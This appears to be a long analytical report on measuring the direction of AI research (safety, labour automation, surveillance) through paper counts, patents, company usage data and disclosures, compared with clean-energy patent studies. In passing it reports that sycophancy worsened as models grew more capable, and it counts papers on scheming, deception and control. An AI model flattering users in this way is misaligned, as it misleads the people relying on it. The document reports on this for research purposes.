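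The LessWrong post includes the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can look for errors, but it gives no error rate. The model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly labelled at most about 0.3 percent of that year's papers as safety. That rate could be higher for 2026, when far more papers are about language models and many mention harmful outputs in passing. Checking a few hundred papers from 2026 by hand would show whether it is.

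The definition probably accounts for some of the growth. It centres on frontier systems, and in 2019 most research on robustness or interpretability dealt with smaller models, such as image classifiers. CSET's largest cluster already had thousands of papers on adversarial examples by 2021, yet the conference count includes only 298 adversarial-robustness papers in eight years. Most of the older ones seem to have been classed as reliability research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to large language models, similar work would have started to count as safety research, even if the researchers were no more interested in safety than before.

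### What the safety papers study

The post also sorts the safety papers into 17 subfields:

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as people intend) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
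| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven others | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Smaller subfields include tests for dangerous capabilities, with 55 papers, and scheming and deception, with 34. Only 9 papers concern control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

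Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had such links, or about one in six. Although the search misses perhaps a tenth of these links, an analyst who identified safety research by its funders would now overlook most of it.

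The post lists several limits. It doesn't count workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. The boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes are fuzzy. The post also doesn't score how much each paper bears on extreme risks, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it too.

### Three papers under two definitions

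Applying ETO's definition and the conference count's to three well-known papers shows how far the two differ. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited face-analysis programs and found that error rates varied with gender and skin colour. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what happens inside networks that recognise images. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of adversarial examples and a way to train networks to resist them.

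| Paper | ETO's definition | Conference count's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of face analysis | Safety (unwanted bias) | Ethics and fairness |
| Looking inside image networks | Safety (explainability) | Probably reliability and explainable AI |
| Training against adversarial examples | Safety (robustness) | Probably reliability and explainable AI |

ETO's definition fits all three papers, and the narrower one probably fits none of them. The second and third would fit the narrower definition if they were about a frontier language model. Silva's version of that definition explicitly assigns work on explanation and robustness to a separate class when it concerns "narrow or deployed models". So the same technique can count as safety or not depending on which model researchers tested it on.

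ETO's answer for the third paper is also less certain than the table suggests. Under ETO's guidance, an article is less likely to qualify if benchmark performance gains are critical to its case, and papers proposing new defences usually report such gains. The narrower definition also includes some work that ETO's leaves out. The conference count has a policy and governance subfield with 26 papers, whereas ETO excludes most policy research.

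Counting ethics research as safety research can double safety's measured share of AI papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the remaining papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Safety papers make up 2.8 percent of the corpus if only the first group counts, 3.4 percent if papers using both kinds of terms are added, and 6.3 percent if all three groups count.

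ETO's broader definition gives a lower share (3 percent) than the conference count (4.2 percent), largely because the two cover different years. For 2019 to 2024, the years that ETO covers, the conference share is only 1.9 percent, and the next two years raise the average. The corpora also differ, since ETO's includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, most of which probably have little to do with safety even in the broad sense. If ETO applied its classifier to the three conferences alone, it would probably find well over 3 percent.

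### Counting what AI companies publish

ETO's figures also allow a rough comparison of companies. From 2019 to 2024, safety made up 9 percent of IBM's AI articles, 8 percent of Amazon's, 7 percent of Microsoft's and Meta's, 5 percent of Tencent's and 3 percent of Alibaba's. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most safety articles, partly because they release much of their research on their own websites.

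*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that is about safety. A program collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model then used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

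The share of research about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke, given the company's reputation for concentrating on safety. Finke concluded that readers judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

But Finke also doubts that the share of titles shows how much effort each company puts into safety, which is what people want to know. A post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. Anthropic's share may also have declined only because its product teams began to post more. The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so a yearly share of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Fitting a curve across several years reduces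 this uncertainty, but Finke reports that the three companies' ranges still overlap or nearly do.

Readers of Finke's cross-post on a discussion forum found another problem. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. If a company published ten safety posts and ten others each year, then moved five of the safety posts to a website the program didn't search, its measured safety share would fall from 50 to 33 percent without any change in its research. Another reader objected that companies keep most of their work on improving language models unpublished, so the count of total research is also incomplete. Finke planned a second version that would include the alignment blog, and suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors.

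### Does safety research make AI safer?

A more basic objection to classifying research by topic, as all these counts do, is that some safety research also makes models more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down, and companies then used it to turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people find useful.

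A paper's topic label can't show whether the work reduces harm overall. Suppose a training method halves the chance that a chatbot gives a harmful answer but also makes the chatbot more useful, so people ask it four times as many questions. The total number of harmful answers would double, but the paper that introduced the method would still belong under alignment training.

Toner and Acharya had a similar problem with reward learning, which they found fit "safety" less well than robustness or interpretability did. They knew of researchers who worked on it because they worried about badly specified goals. But much of the work in the reward learning clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

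The overlap also affects how researchers measure progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) combines models' results on tests of general ability into a single capability score, then checks how closely their results on safety tests follow it. Results on about half of the safety tests were closely linked to the capability score. Scores for alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness and resistance to fixed adversarial attacks mostly rose with capability. Scores for bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were fairly weakly linked to it. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the risk of helping someone build weapons got worse as models became more capable.

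A company could therefore improve its results on many safety tests just by training a larger model. This finding about tests doesn't establish that safety papers make models more capable. A safety method could produce a real improvement on a test whose scores also rise with general ability, but researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the method or general ability had raised it.

Leaving the most entangled subfields, alignment training and scalable oversight, out of the conference figures removes 621 papers and cuts the overall share from 4.2 to 3.1 percent. That seems too strict, because a model that better understands what people want may be both more useful and less likely to cause harm by accident. Companies are also more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products. The remaining subfields are entangled too, since red-teaming papers can help attackers as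 well as defenders, and knowing how a model works inside can help people build a stronger one.

Most safety papers don't measure effects outside the model. Silva found that 94 percent of them rely on automated metrics, and only 11 percent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of the reason is that researchers can't observe how often a future system causes a catastrophe, so they test present models and assume the results carry over. Mentioning a harm in an abstract also isn't evidence that a paper helps reduce it.

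Some people in the field doubt that a large number of papers means much progress. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers and grew by adding papers that cited at least three of them and that the AI model Claude classified with high confidence as being about safety. It now holds almost 4,000. Its creator, a newcomer to the field, thinks most of them do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because academics gain more from publishing new results than from preventing harm. This is one person's impression, and the database leaves out much of the work published as blog posts. But counting papers does give a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a method that every major company adopts.

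### Safety in patents

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety patents, and neither the CPC nor the USPTO's dataset has a category for them. A keyword search would return many patents for automatic brakes, factory robots that stop when someone comes near, and cameras that spot fires. ETO's definition excludes these because they use AI to make something else safer.

ETO records when a patent cites a paper, although its database doesn't contain the patents. Researchers could use these records to find patents that cite safety papers but, as with surveillance, a citation doesn't show what the invention is for. A patent that cites a paper on adversarial examples might cover a way to stop people from fooling a face recognition system.

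The closest existing work is Pelaez and colleagues' study of public-value statements in AI patents. Those statements cover promises such as clean energy and data protection, so most would not count as safety under either definition. Their method could be adapted by adding rules that distinguish making an AI system safe from using AI to make something else safe. Someone would then have to check a sample by hand, because safety patents are probably so rare that false positives would outnumber them.

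## What AI work leaves no trace in papers and patents?

Every measure so far counts only documents that somebody decided to make public, and companies and governments keep much of their AI work unpublished. This biases the estimated share of research devoted to each aim, because research with some aims is more likely to be published than research with others.

### Research that companies don't publish

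The companies that build the most advanced models have become more secretive. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or length of training for several of their largest systems. The blog Roughly Daily quotes a *Science* report headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research".

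The large companies still publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. About 12 percent of the papers (1,178) dealt with safety or reliability. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release. Outsiders can't easily study how the companies' products behave in use, because the companies hold the data.

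*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) suggests that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications. Its aim is usually the most obvious, so published research probably looks more general than AI research as a whole.

Selective publication can distort the share of safety research a great deal. If s is safety's true share of a company's projects, p is the fraction of safety projects it publishes, and q is the fraction of other projects it publishes, then

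published share = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

Suppose 10 percent of a company's projects are about safety, and the company publishes 60 percent of both its safety work and its other work. Safety's share of its publications is then also 10 percent. If the company keeps publishing 60 percent of its safety work but only 20 percent of its other work, that share rises to 25 percent, even though nobody has moved to a safety project.

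The bias can also go the other way and make safety work look rarer than it is. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that attacks on AI systems make good papers because they reveal weaknesses, while companies gain little from describing their defences in detail. The literature may therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if companies use plenty of them. This may partly explain why the conference count included more papers on red-teaming than on safeguards. Paper counts also miss safety work that companies release as blog posts or reports. Without knowing p and q, an analyst can't tell whether the published share is too high or too low.

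More AI work may go unrecorded in papers and patents as companies use AI to do research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the researchers interviewed gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public knows particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

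### Secrets and strategic patents

A company can patent a new method or keep it as a trade secret. A patent requires publishing the method and is only useful if the company can tell when somebody copies it. A camera maker can buy a rival's camera and see whether it raises an alarm when a person crosses a line, but it is much harder to find out how a rival trained a language model that runs on the rival's own servers. Companies therefore have more reason to patent visible product features than training methods. This probably makes surveillance and industrial automation look larger in patents than they are in research, and it may partly explain why safety patents seem so rare.

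Governments classify some military and intelligence research. The US government can also order the patent office to withhold an application if publishing it would harm national security, and several thousand such orders are in force across all technologies. Papers and patents therefore understate military and surveillance work by an unknown amount. Procurement contracts, which Beraja and colleagues used, and conference sponsors, which Garcia and Katirai used, can reveal some of the organisations involved, but not what they are building in secret.

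Other patents have little research behind them. Companies collect patents to trade for licences, to threaten a countersuit if a rival sues, or to block competitors. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as others don't threaten it. If one company protects a warehouse robot with a single patent and another, with a different legal strategy, protects a similar robot with ten, the second robot counts ten times as much in a measure of automation research that counts patents.

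Weighting patents by citations, as Autor and colleagues did, reduces this problem, because few later inventors cite a patent that adds little. The weighting can change the results considerably. For example, Stanford HAI finds that China has more AI patents than the United States, but American ones have more impact.

### A delay of three to four years

A patent that cites a paper typically follows it by three to four years. Anyone who labels papers by the patents that cite them therefore sees only part of what will eventually happen to recent papers:

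observed share = eventual share × fraction of first citing patents that have appeared so far

Suppose 40 percent of each year's papers will eventually have a surveillance patent that cites them. With a plausible delay, an analyst working in 2026 might see the following:

| Year of paper | Fraction of first citing patents so far | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 95% | 38% |
| 2020 | 80% | 32% |
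| 2022 | 55% | 22% |
| 2023 | 35% | 14% |
| 2024 | 15% | 6% |
| 2025 | 5% | 2% |

Surveillance research seems to fall sharply, although nothing has changed. The analyst could instead count only patents that appear within four years of each paper, which gives 22 percent for every year with four full years of data but leaves out all papers after 2022. Dividing each observed share by the fraction in the middle column would cover later years, but it assumes the delay never changes, and the estimate for 2025 would depend on a handful of early patents.

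The delay matters less for a share of patent-cited papers, such as Kalluri and colleagues' 79 percent, because it lowers both the numerator and the denominator. The share can still mislead if some uses reach patents faster than others. If surveillance companies file sooner than medical ones, the newest papers will look more focused on surveillance than they are.

Labels based on a document's own text have a shorter delay, about eighteen months for a patent application and very little for a preprint. Comparing papers and patents published in the same year therefore means comparing research from different years.

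These delays are long enough that the way people use AI can change substantially before patents start to cite the research behind it. Papers from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would typically have begun to get citing patents only in late 2025. Many datasets end even earlier, such as Hötte and colleagues' in 2019. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) notes that most use a year earlier took the form of a conversation, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out largely by itself.

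### One model, many aims

Even an up-to-date and complete record would have trouble with general-purpose models. A machine that sorts mail does one job, so its patent says a lot about whose work it might affect. An insurance company could give one language model four different sets of instructions:

- settle small claims without a person
- draft an assessment for a claims handler to correct
- read the handlers' messages and report rule-breaking
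- check another model's answers for dangerous content before customers see them

With a few paragraphs of instructions, an insurer could set the same model to replace workers, assist them, monitor them or make another AI system safer. The insurer is unlikely to publish or patent those instructions, and the researchers who described the model would not have known about them. Labelling the research by what the model can do would give it all four aims, while labelling it by its stated purpose might give it none.

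Anthropic's June edition includes some evidence that use depends on more than the model. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and compares Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, with the company's chat and office products. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points more on average. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. For a blog post, the median conversation in the chat and office products had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

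The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Claude Code may attract people who would delegate more anyway, so the product may not be the whole cause. Either way, nobody could have worked out the difference from a technical paper about Sonnet.

General-purpose models cause the most difficulty in separating research aimed at automation from research aimed at augmentation. They cause less difficulty in identifying research on specialised surveillance tasks, such as person re-identification, or on the safety of the models themselves, because the topic of such a paper still gives some indication of its aim.

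### What usage records add

If instructions and products determine what a model is for, records of its use are an obvious place to look. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude classify conversations from free and paid individual accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a task and gave little further input or only feedback on the result, and as augmentation if the user wanted to learn something, worked through a task with Claude, or asked Claude to check the user's own work. By these definitions, 57 percent of conversations were augmentation and 43 percent were automation.

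Companies can build Claude into their own software through a programming interface. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that 77 percent of the traffic through this interface was automated, compared with about half of the conversations on the Claude.ai chat website. Part of the difference comes from the interface itself, since a program sends the requests and there may be no person present to discuss the answer.

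In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) slightly revised the first figures and added data for November 2025. In March, Anthropic (2026) added data for February 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land gives the share of augmenting conversations in the February data.

| Period | Augmenting share on Claude.ai | Automating share on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | 56% (first reported as 57%) | 41% (first reported as 43%) |
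| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not given |

The trend depends on the starting point. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison of 52 percent with 47 percent covers only the recovery after August 2025, and augmentation was still below its first reported level in February 2026. Some of the change may also come from the classifier. When Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with an older version of Claude, the automating share was 45 percent instead of 49, a difference as large as the whole decline in automation from August to November.

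Anthropic's March edition reports that automation "decreased sharply" among businesses, but this may not mean that companies handed less work to Claude. Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic, and it splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. Some of these requests may look collaborative even when an engineer delegated the whole job. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The main text of the June edition, the latest, doesn't update the overall split for either group.

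Usage records show how people use AI much more directly than papers or patents do, but they cover only one company's customers, and the company's own model labels them. Many of the conversations also aren't about work. In February 2026, 42 percent of those on Claude.ai were personal and another 12 percent were coursework.

The labels also describe only how the user and Claude interact, so they don't show what happens to other workers. If a shop owner revises a brochure with Claude over ten rounds, the conversation is labeled augmenting, even if the shop used to pay a designer for brochures. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see how people use what Claude produces. In a survey for the June edition, 27 percent of the roughly 9,700 respondents reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, so this kind of replacement may be fairly common. But about 30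 percent of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American employees, so they are far from typical workers.

Interviews can reveal effects that usage records miss. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A job that a company never advertises doesn't appear in conversation logs or patents. But the interviews cover only Anthropic's customers, who may differ from companies that tried AI and gave up on it.

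### What workers want automated

Another approach is to ask workers what they would like AI to do and compare their answers with what developers are building. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do each task completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46 percent of all tasks, but for only 17 percent of tasks in arts, design and media.

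Shao and colleagues then had 52 AI experts rate how well current systems could do each task, and used the two ratings to sort the tasks into four zones:

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | Green light | R&D opportunity |
| Workers don't want it | Red light | Low priority |

Shao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to match the tasks with start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and with research papers on AI agents. Forty-one percent of the matches between start-ups and tasks fell in the two zones where workers don't want automation, which they call a critical mismatch. But the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between the zones. That suggests start-ups pay little attention to workers' wishes, not that they prefer tasks workers want to keep.

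The research papers were more concentrated in the R&D opportunity zone, which looks more encouraging, but the three tasks with the most papers all belonged to computer scientists and programmers. The top task (1,169 papers) was applying theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology. Almost any paper on AI agents could match that task, because it describes AI researchers' own work. The matches may therefore reflect who does the research more than whose work it would change.

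Unlike patents, the survey shows whether the people who do a task would welcome help with it. But it has biases, because Shao and colleagues recruited people through two online work platforms and LinkedIn, and some workers may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs. Like patent-based exposure scores, the survey covers only existing tasks. Workers' preferences can also differ from their interests, since someone may be glad to hand over a tedious task without realizing that their job depends on it.

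Shao and colleagues also compared their survey with Anthropic's early data and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of Claude use. This might mean that AI isn't reaching the people who want it most, or it might just mean that those occupations employ few people.

### Asking companies what they work on

Companies could report how they divide their research effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. Several would also help to measure the direction of that research, including how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how the company divides its computing power among research activities. Others would compare how much AI speeds up safety work with how much it speeds up capabilities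 work.

Such figures would measure effort directly, without waiting for a publication. Some, such as headcount, would be fairly easy to produce because companies already have the data. Tracking researchers' time would require new software and raise privacy concerns, and reporting computing power by purpose would require a system for classifying what each computation is for. Because some figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. The figures would reveal much less about whether a company's products replace or assist workers elsewhere.

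Even accurate disclosures could differ, depending on what a company measures. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and their projects use 2 percent of its computing power. Safety's share is then 10 percent by headcount and 2 percent by computing power. Both figures can be right, since some safety work needs little computing power, but a company that can choose would probably publish the higher one. It would also have a reason to call more of its work safety research if funding depended on the label.

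Some companies disclose figures voluntarily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio indicates how much work AI does there, but not how much of it serves safety or any other aim. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, complain that companies disclose such information sporadically and use different metrics, which makes comparison difficult.

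Outside checks would make the figures more credible, but companies have so far limited them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public version of the most extensive independent assessment to date left out most of the decisive evidence. The assessors had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

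## Have measures of research direction tracked real change?

As long as AI companies limit outside checks on their figures, papers and patents will remain the main public evidence of where AI research is heading. A measure built from them is useful only if it changes when the research does. Economists have tested this thoroughly for clean-energy patents, fairly well for patents that affect jobs, and hardly at all for surveillance or AI safety research.

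### Four tests, from easy to hard

The easiest test compares a measure's labels with those of people who have read the documents. Agreement shows only that the program applies the definition as people would. A harder test compares the measure with one that someone else built using a different method. The two methods may still make the same mistake, as different language models often do.

A harder test is whether the measure responds to a known change in incentives. If packers' wages rise, firms have more reason to invent packing machines, so a measure of automation should go up while a measure of unrelated inventions should not. The hardest test is whether the measure predicts a later change outside the papers and patents, such as a fall in the number of packers. In both tests, researchers have to rule out other causes.

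Labelling errors make a response to incentives harder to detect. From the earlier formula for the measured share,

measured growth ÷ true growth = true share × (recall − false-positive rate) ÷ measured share

where growth is the percentage change in the share. With the earlier example's recall of 80 percent and false-positive rate of 2 percent, an incentive that raised a true share of 2 percent by a tenth would raise the measured share by only 4.4 percent, and a small study might find nothing. With a true share of 30 percent, the measured rise would be 9.2 percent. Safety and other rare aims are therefore at a disadvantage before the test begins.

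*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compares patents with American census data going back to 1850, the longest test against later outcomes. The table includes this study and the main measures for labour, surveillance and safety. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have published a test of the measure against later outcomes.

| Measure | Human labels | Other methods | Changed incentives | Later outcomes |
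|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour** | | | | |
| Webb's exposure scores | Untested | Mixed: partly agree with another patent-based score, unrelated to two popular scores | Untested | Passed for robots and software, untested for AI |
| Septiandri and colleagues' scores | No accuracy figure | Mixed: partly agree with Webb's | Untested | Passed for robots and software, untested for AI |
| Mann and Püttmann's automation patents | Partly passed: 77% agreement | Failed: little overlap with narrower labels | Untested | Passed: local employment |
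| Hémous and colleagues' automation patents | Untested | Failed: little overlap with broader labels | Passed: low-skill wages | Partly passed: manufacturing employment only |
| Autor and colleagues' two exposures | Untested | Untested | Untested | Passed: employment by occupation |
| Chen and Wang's AI functions | No accuracy figure | Untested | Untested | Partly passed: firms' productivity and costs |
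| Schmidt and colleagues' exposure | Untested | Partly passed: task lists resemble official ones | Untested | Passed after 1910, failed for 1880–1920 |
| **Surveillance** | | | | |
| Acharya and colleagues' six tasks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Kalluri and colleagues' word list | Weak: flags far fewer patents than readers do | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| **Safety** | | | | |
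| ETO's classifier | Partly passed: 73% precision, 80% recall | Partly passed: similar direction of growth | Untested | Untested |
| Conference count | Untested | Partly passed: same trend as Silva's | Untested | Untested |

No one has applied either of the two harder tests to a measure of surveillance or safety research. Beraja and colleagues came closest when they found that Chinese facial-recognition companies produced more software after winning police contracts. But they used software registrations instead of papers or patents, and the companies' commercial output rose too, so the finding is better evidence of a change in the amount of work than in its direction.

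### Clean-energy patents

Clean energy is the best precedent for testing such measures. The CPC has a set of codes beginning with Y02 for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it, such as Y02E for energy and Y02T for transport. These codes supplement a patent's ordinary ones, so a battery patent is classed as both an electrical invention and climate technology. Specialist examiners at the European Patent Office designed searches to assign the codes, and the office ran them on old patents as well as new ones. According to the consultancy Swiss Economics, 2 percent of the more than 2.5 million patents filed at the office since 1978 count as low-carbon, which makes this category about as rare as AI safety.

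The first major test predates these codes. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, asked whether higher energy prices led to more energy patents in the United States between 1970 and 1994. According to an earlier draft of the study (Popp, 1999), he chose patents by looking through the more than 50,000 subclasses the US patent office then had for those that matched energy technologies described by the Department of Energy and in the scientific literature. He dropped any technology that had no clear subclass, a rule that would have excluded AI safety.

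Popp measured each technology's share of all successful American patent applications in a year. This share tracks the direction of invention better than a count does, because a change in patent law that encouraged everybody to file more would raise the counts but leave the shares roughly the same.

The response was fast. Inventors applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, as the first oil crisis pushed up energy prices. In a later summary, Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across eleven technologies. A lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices would therefore eventually raise these technologies' share of patents by about 3.5 percent. In his model, the fraction of this effect that has appeared after *n* years is

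1 − 0.829ⁿ

which gives 61 percent after five years and 85 percent after ten.

The result depends on how the model treats the supply of ideas. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns. Later energy patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests that inventors had already found many of the best ideas. When he replaced the citation data with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce patenting in the same set of patents, the opposite of the expected effect.

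Popp's draft suggests that part of the early surge came from existing ideas that became worth bringing to market once energy was expensive, rather than from new research. Patenting can therefore respond to an incentive before researchers change what they work on.

Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar effect in data on industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 percent higher, industries produced 3.4 percent more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions was 4.8 percent higher. The ratio is closer to what Popp measured, and the two estimates are reasonably similar. But Popp also discusses a study of American industries in which higher spending on pollution control went with more research spending but not with more patents, so a change in research doesn't always show up in patents.

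The car industry provides a stricter test because it has two competing kinds of engine. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty, across 80 countries. They estimated the fuel price each firm faced by giving more weight to countries where it had patented more, much as Hémous and colleagues later did with wages. Firms facing higher fuel prices, taxes included, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, a combination that a general boom in patenting could not explain. Firms that had mostly patented dirty technology also tended to keep doing so, which suggests that a company's patent record helps predict what it will work on next.

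Calel and Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), studied the European carbon market, which opened in 2005 and requires power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions. Low-carbon patenting was already growing, so comparing patents before and after 2005 would have overstated the market's effect. The rules cover only installations above certain sizes, so similar firms can differ in whether they are regulated. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and found that the market had raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patents.

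Swiss Economics notes that the researchers had to drop firms without a close match, and that they identified low-carbon patents using the European Patent Office's own labels, so the study tested those labels directly. Regulated firms file only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents, so an effect of this size would hardly change the European total, and anyone who watched only the overall share of low-carbon patents would have missed it.

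### From patents to energy use

Energy patents have also passed the test against later outcomes. Popp matched energy patents to 13 energy-intensive industries that used the inventions and calculated each industry's stock of knowledge:

knowledge in year t = Σ over earlier years of (patents from s years ago × e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))))

The first exponential reduces the weight of old patents at rate β₁ as they become obsolete. The other term gives new patents a low weight, which rises at rate β₂ as other firms have time to adopt them. Popp then estimated how energy use changed with this stock. About a third of the short-run fall in energy use after a price rise came from new inventions, and the rest from firms using less energy with their existing technology. The median patent saved these industries $14.5 million of energy in the long run, compared with about $2.25 million of research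 spending per patent.

Another of Popp's studies shows how patent counts can mislead. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations. Before 1990, American rules required most new plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of it, and plants gained nothing by removing more. Inventors patented many scrubber improvements, but these lowered running costs without increasing the share removed. The 1990 Clean Air Act let plants trade pollution permits, which rewarded further reductions. The number of scrubber patents fell, but each year's new knowledge now raised the removal rate by 1.71 percent. A count of scrubber patents would have suggested that inventors were losing interest in clean air, when their work had begun to make scrubbers remove more pollution.

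### Why clean energy is easier to test

The scrubber study was possible because engineers can measure how much sulphur dioxide leaves a chimney. Energy use and carbon emissions are also physical quantities, measured in the same units across countries and decades. Employment and wages are easy to measure too, but they depend on interest rates, trade, schooling and many other things besides technology. For surveillance, researchers could count cameras or government contracts, although secrecy would leave gaps. Safety has no comparable outcome, because nobody can count the accidents that a training method prevented.

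Clean energy also has codes that outsiders apply. An inventor may describe a boiler as green, but the patent office decides whether it gets a Y02 code. For surveillance, the closest equivalent is the CPC heading for recognising images in surveillance or monitoring. It would miss many surveillance patents, including some for face recognition, but researchers could at least test whether patents under it increase after governments buy more camera systems. Automation and safety have no such headings, so a safety classifier relies mostly on words that researchers choose.

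The line between clean and dirty technologies is also fairly clear, although the hybrid cars that Aghion and colleagues count as clean still burn petrol. An electric motor produces no exhaust whoever drives the car, whereas the same diagnostic program can replace a mechanic at one company and assist a mechanic at another. Safety research is similarly hard to classify because some methods for making models safer also make them more capable.

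Labour measures, like clean energy measures, have the advantage of a visible price. Wages differ between countries and change with minimum-wage laws, so Hémous and colleagues could run much the same test as the fuel-price studies. Surveillance has public contracts, but safety research has nothing that works like a fuel price. A large new grant programme would change incentives, but it would reward researchers for describing their work as safety research as well as for doing it.

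### Patents and jobs since 1850

The most ambitious attempt to link patents with later labour outcomes is a long-run study by Schmidt and colleagues. Official descriptions of American jobs begin only in 1939, so they used GPT-4o, with web search, to list about 14 tasks for each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They also used a language model to summarise the main invention in each patent. They then compared the embeddings of tasks and patents, counting a match when the similarity was above the 95th percentile for that decade's tasks.

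A task's exposure is the share of the period's patents that match it. Two numbers then describe an occupation:

mean exposure = average exposure of its tasks

concentration = average of (task's exposure − mean exposure)²

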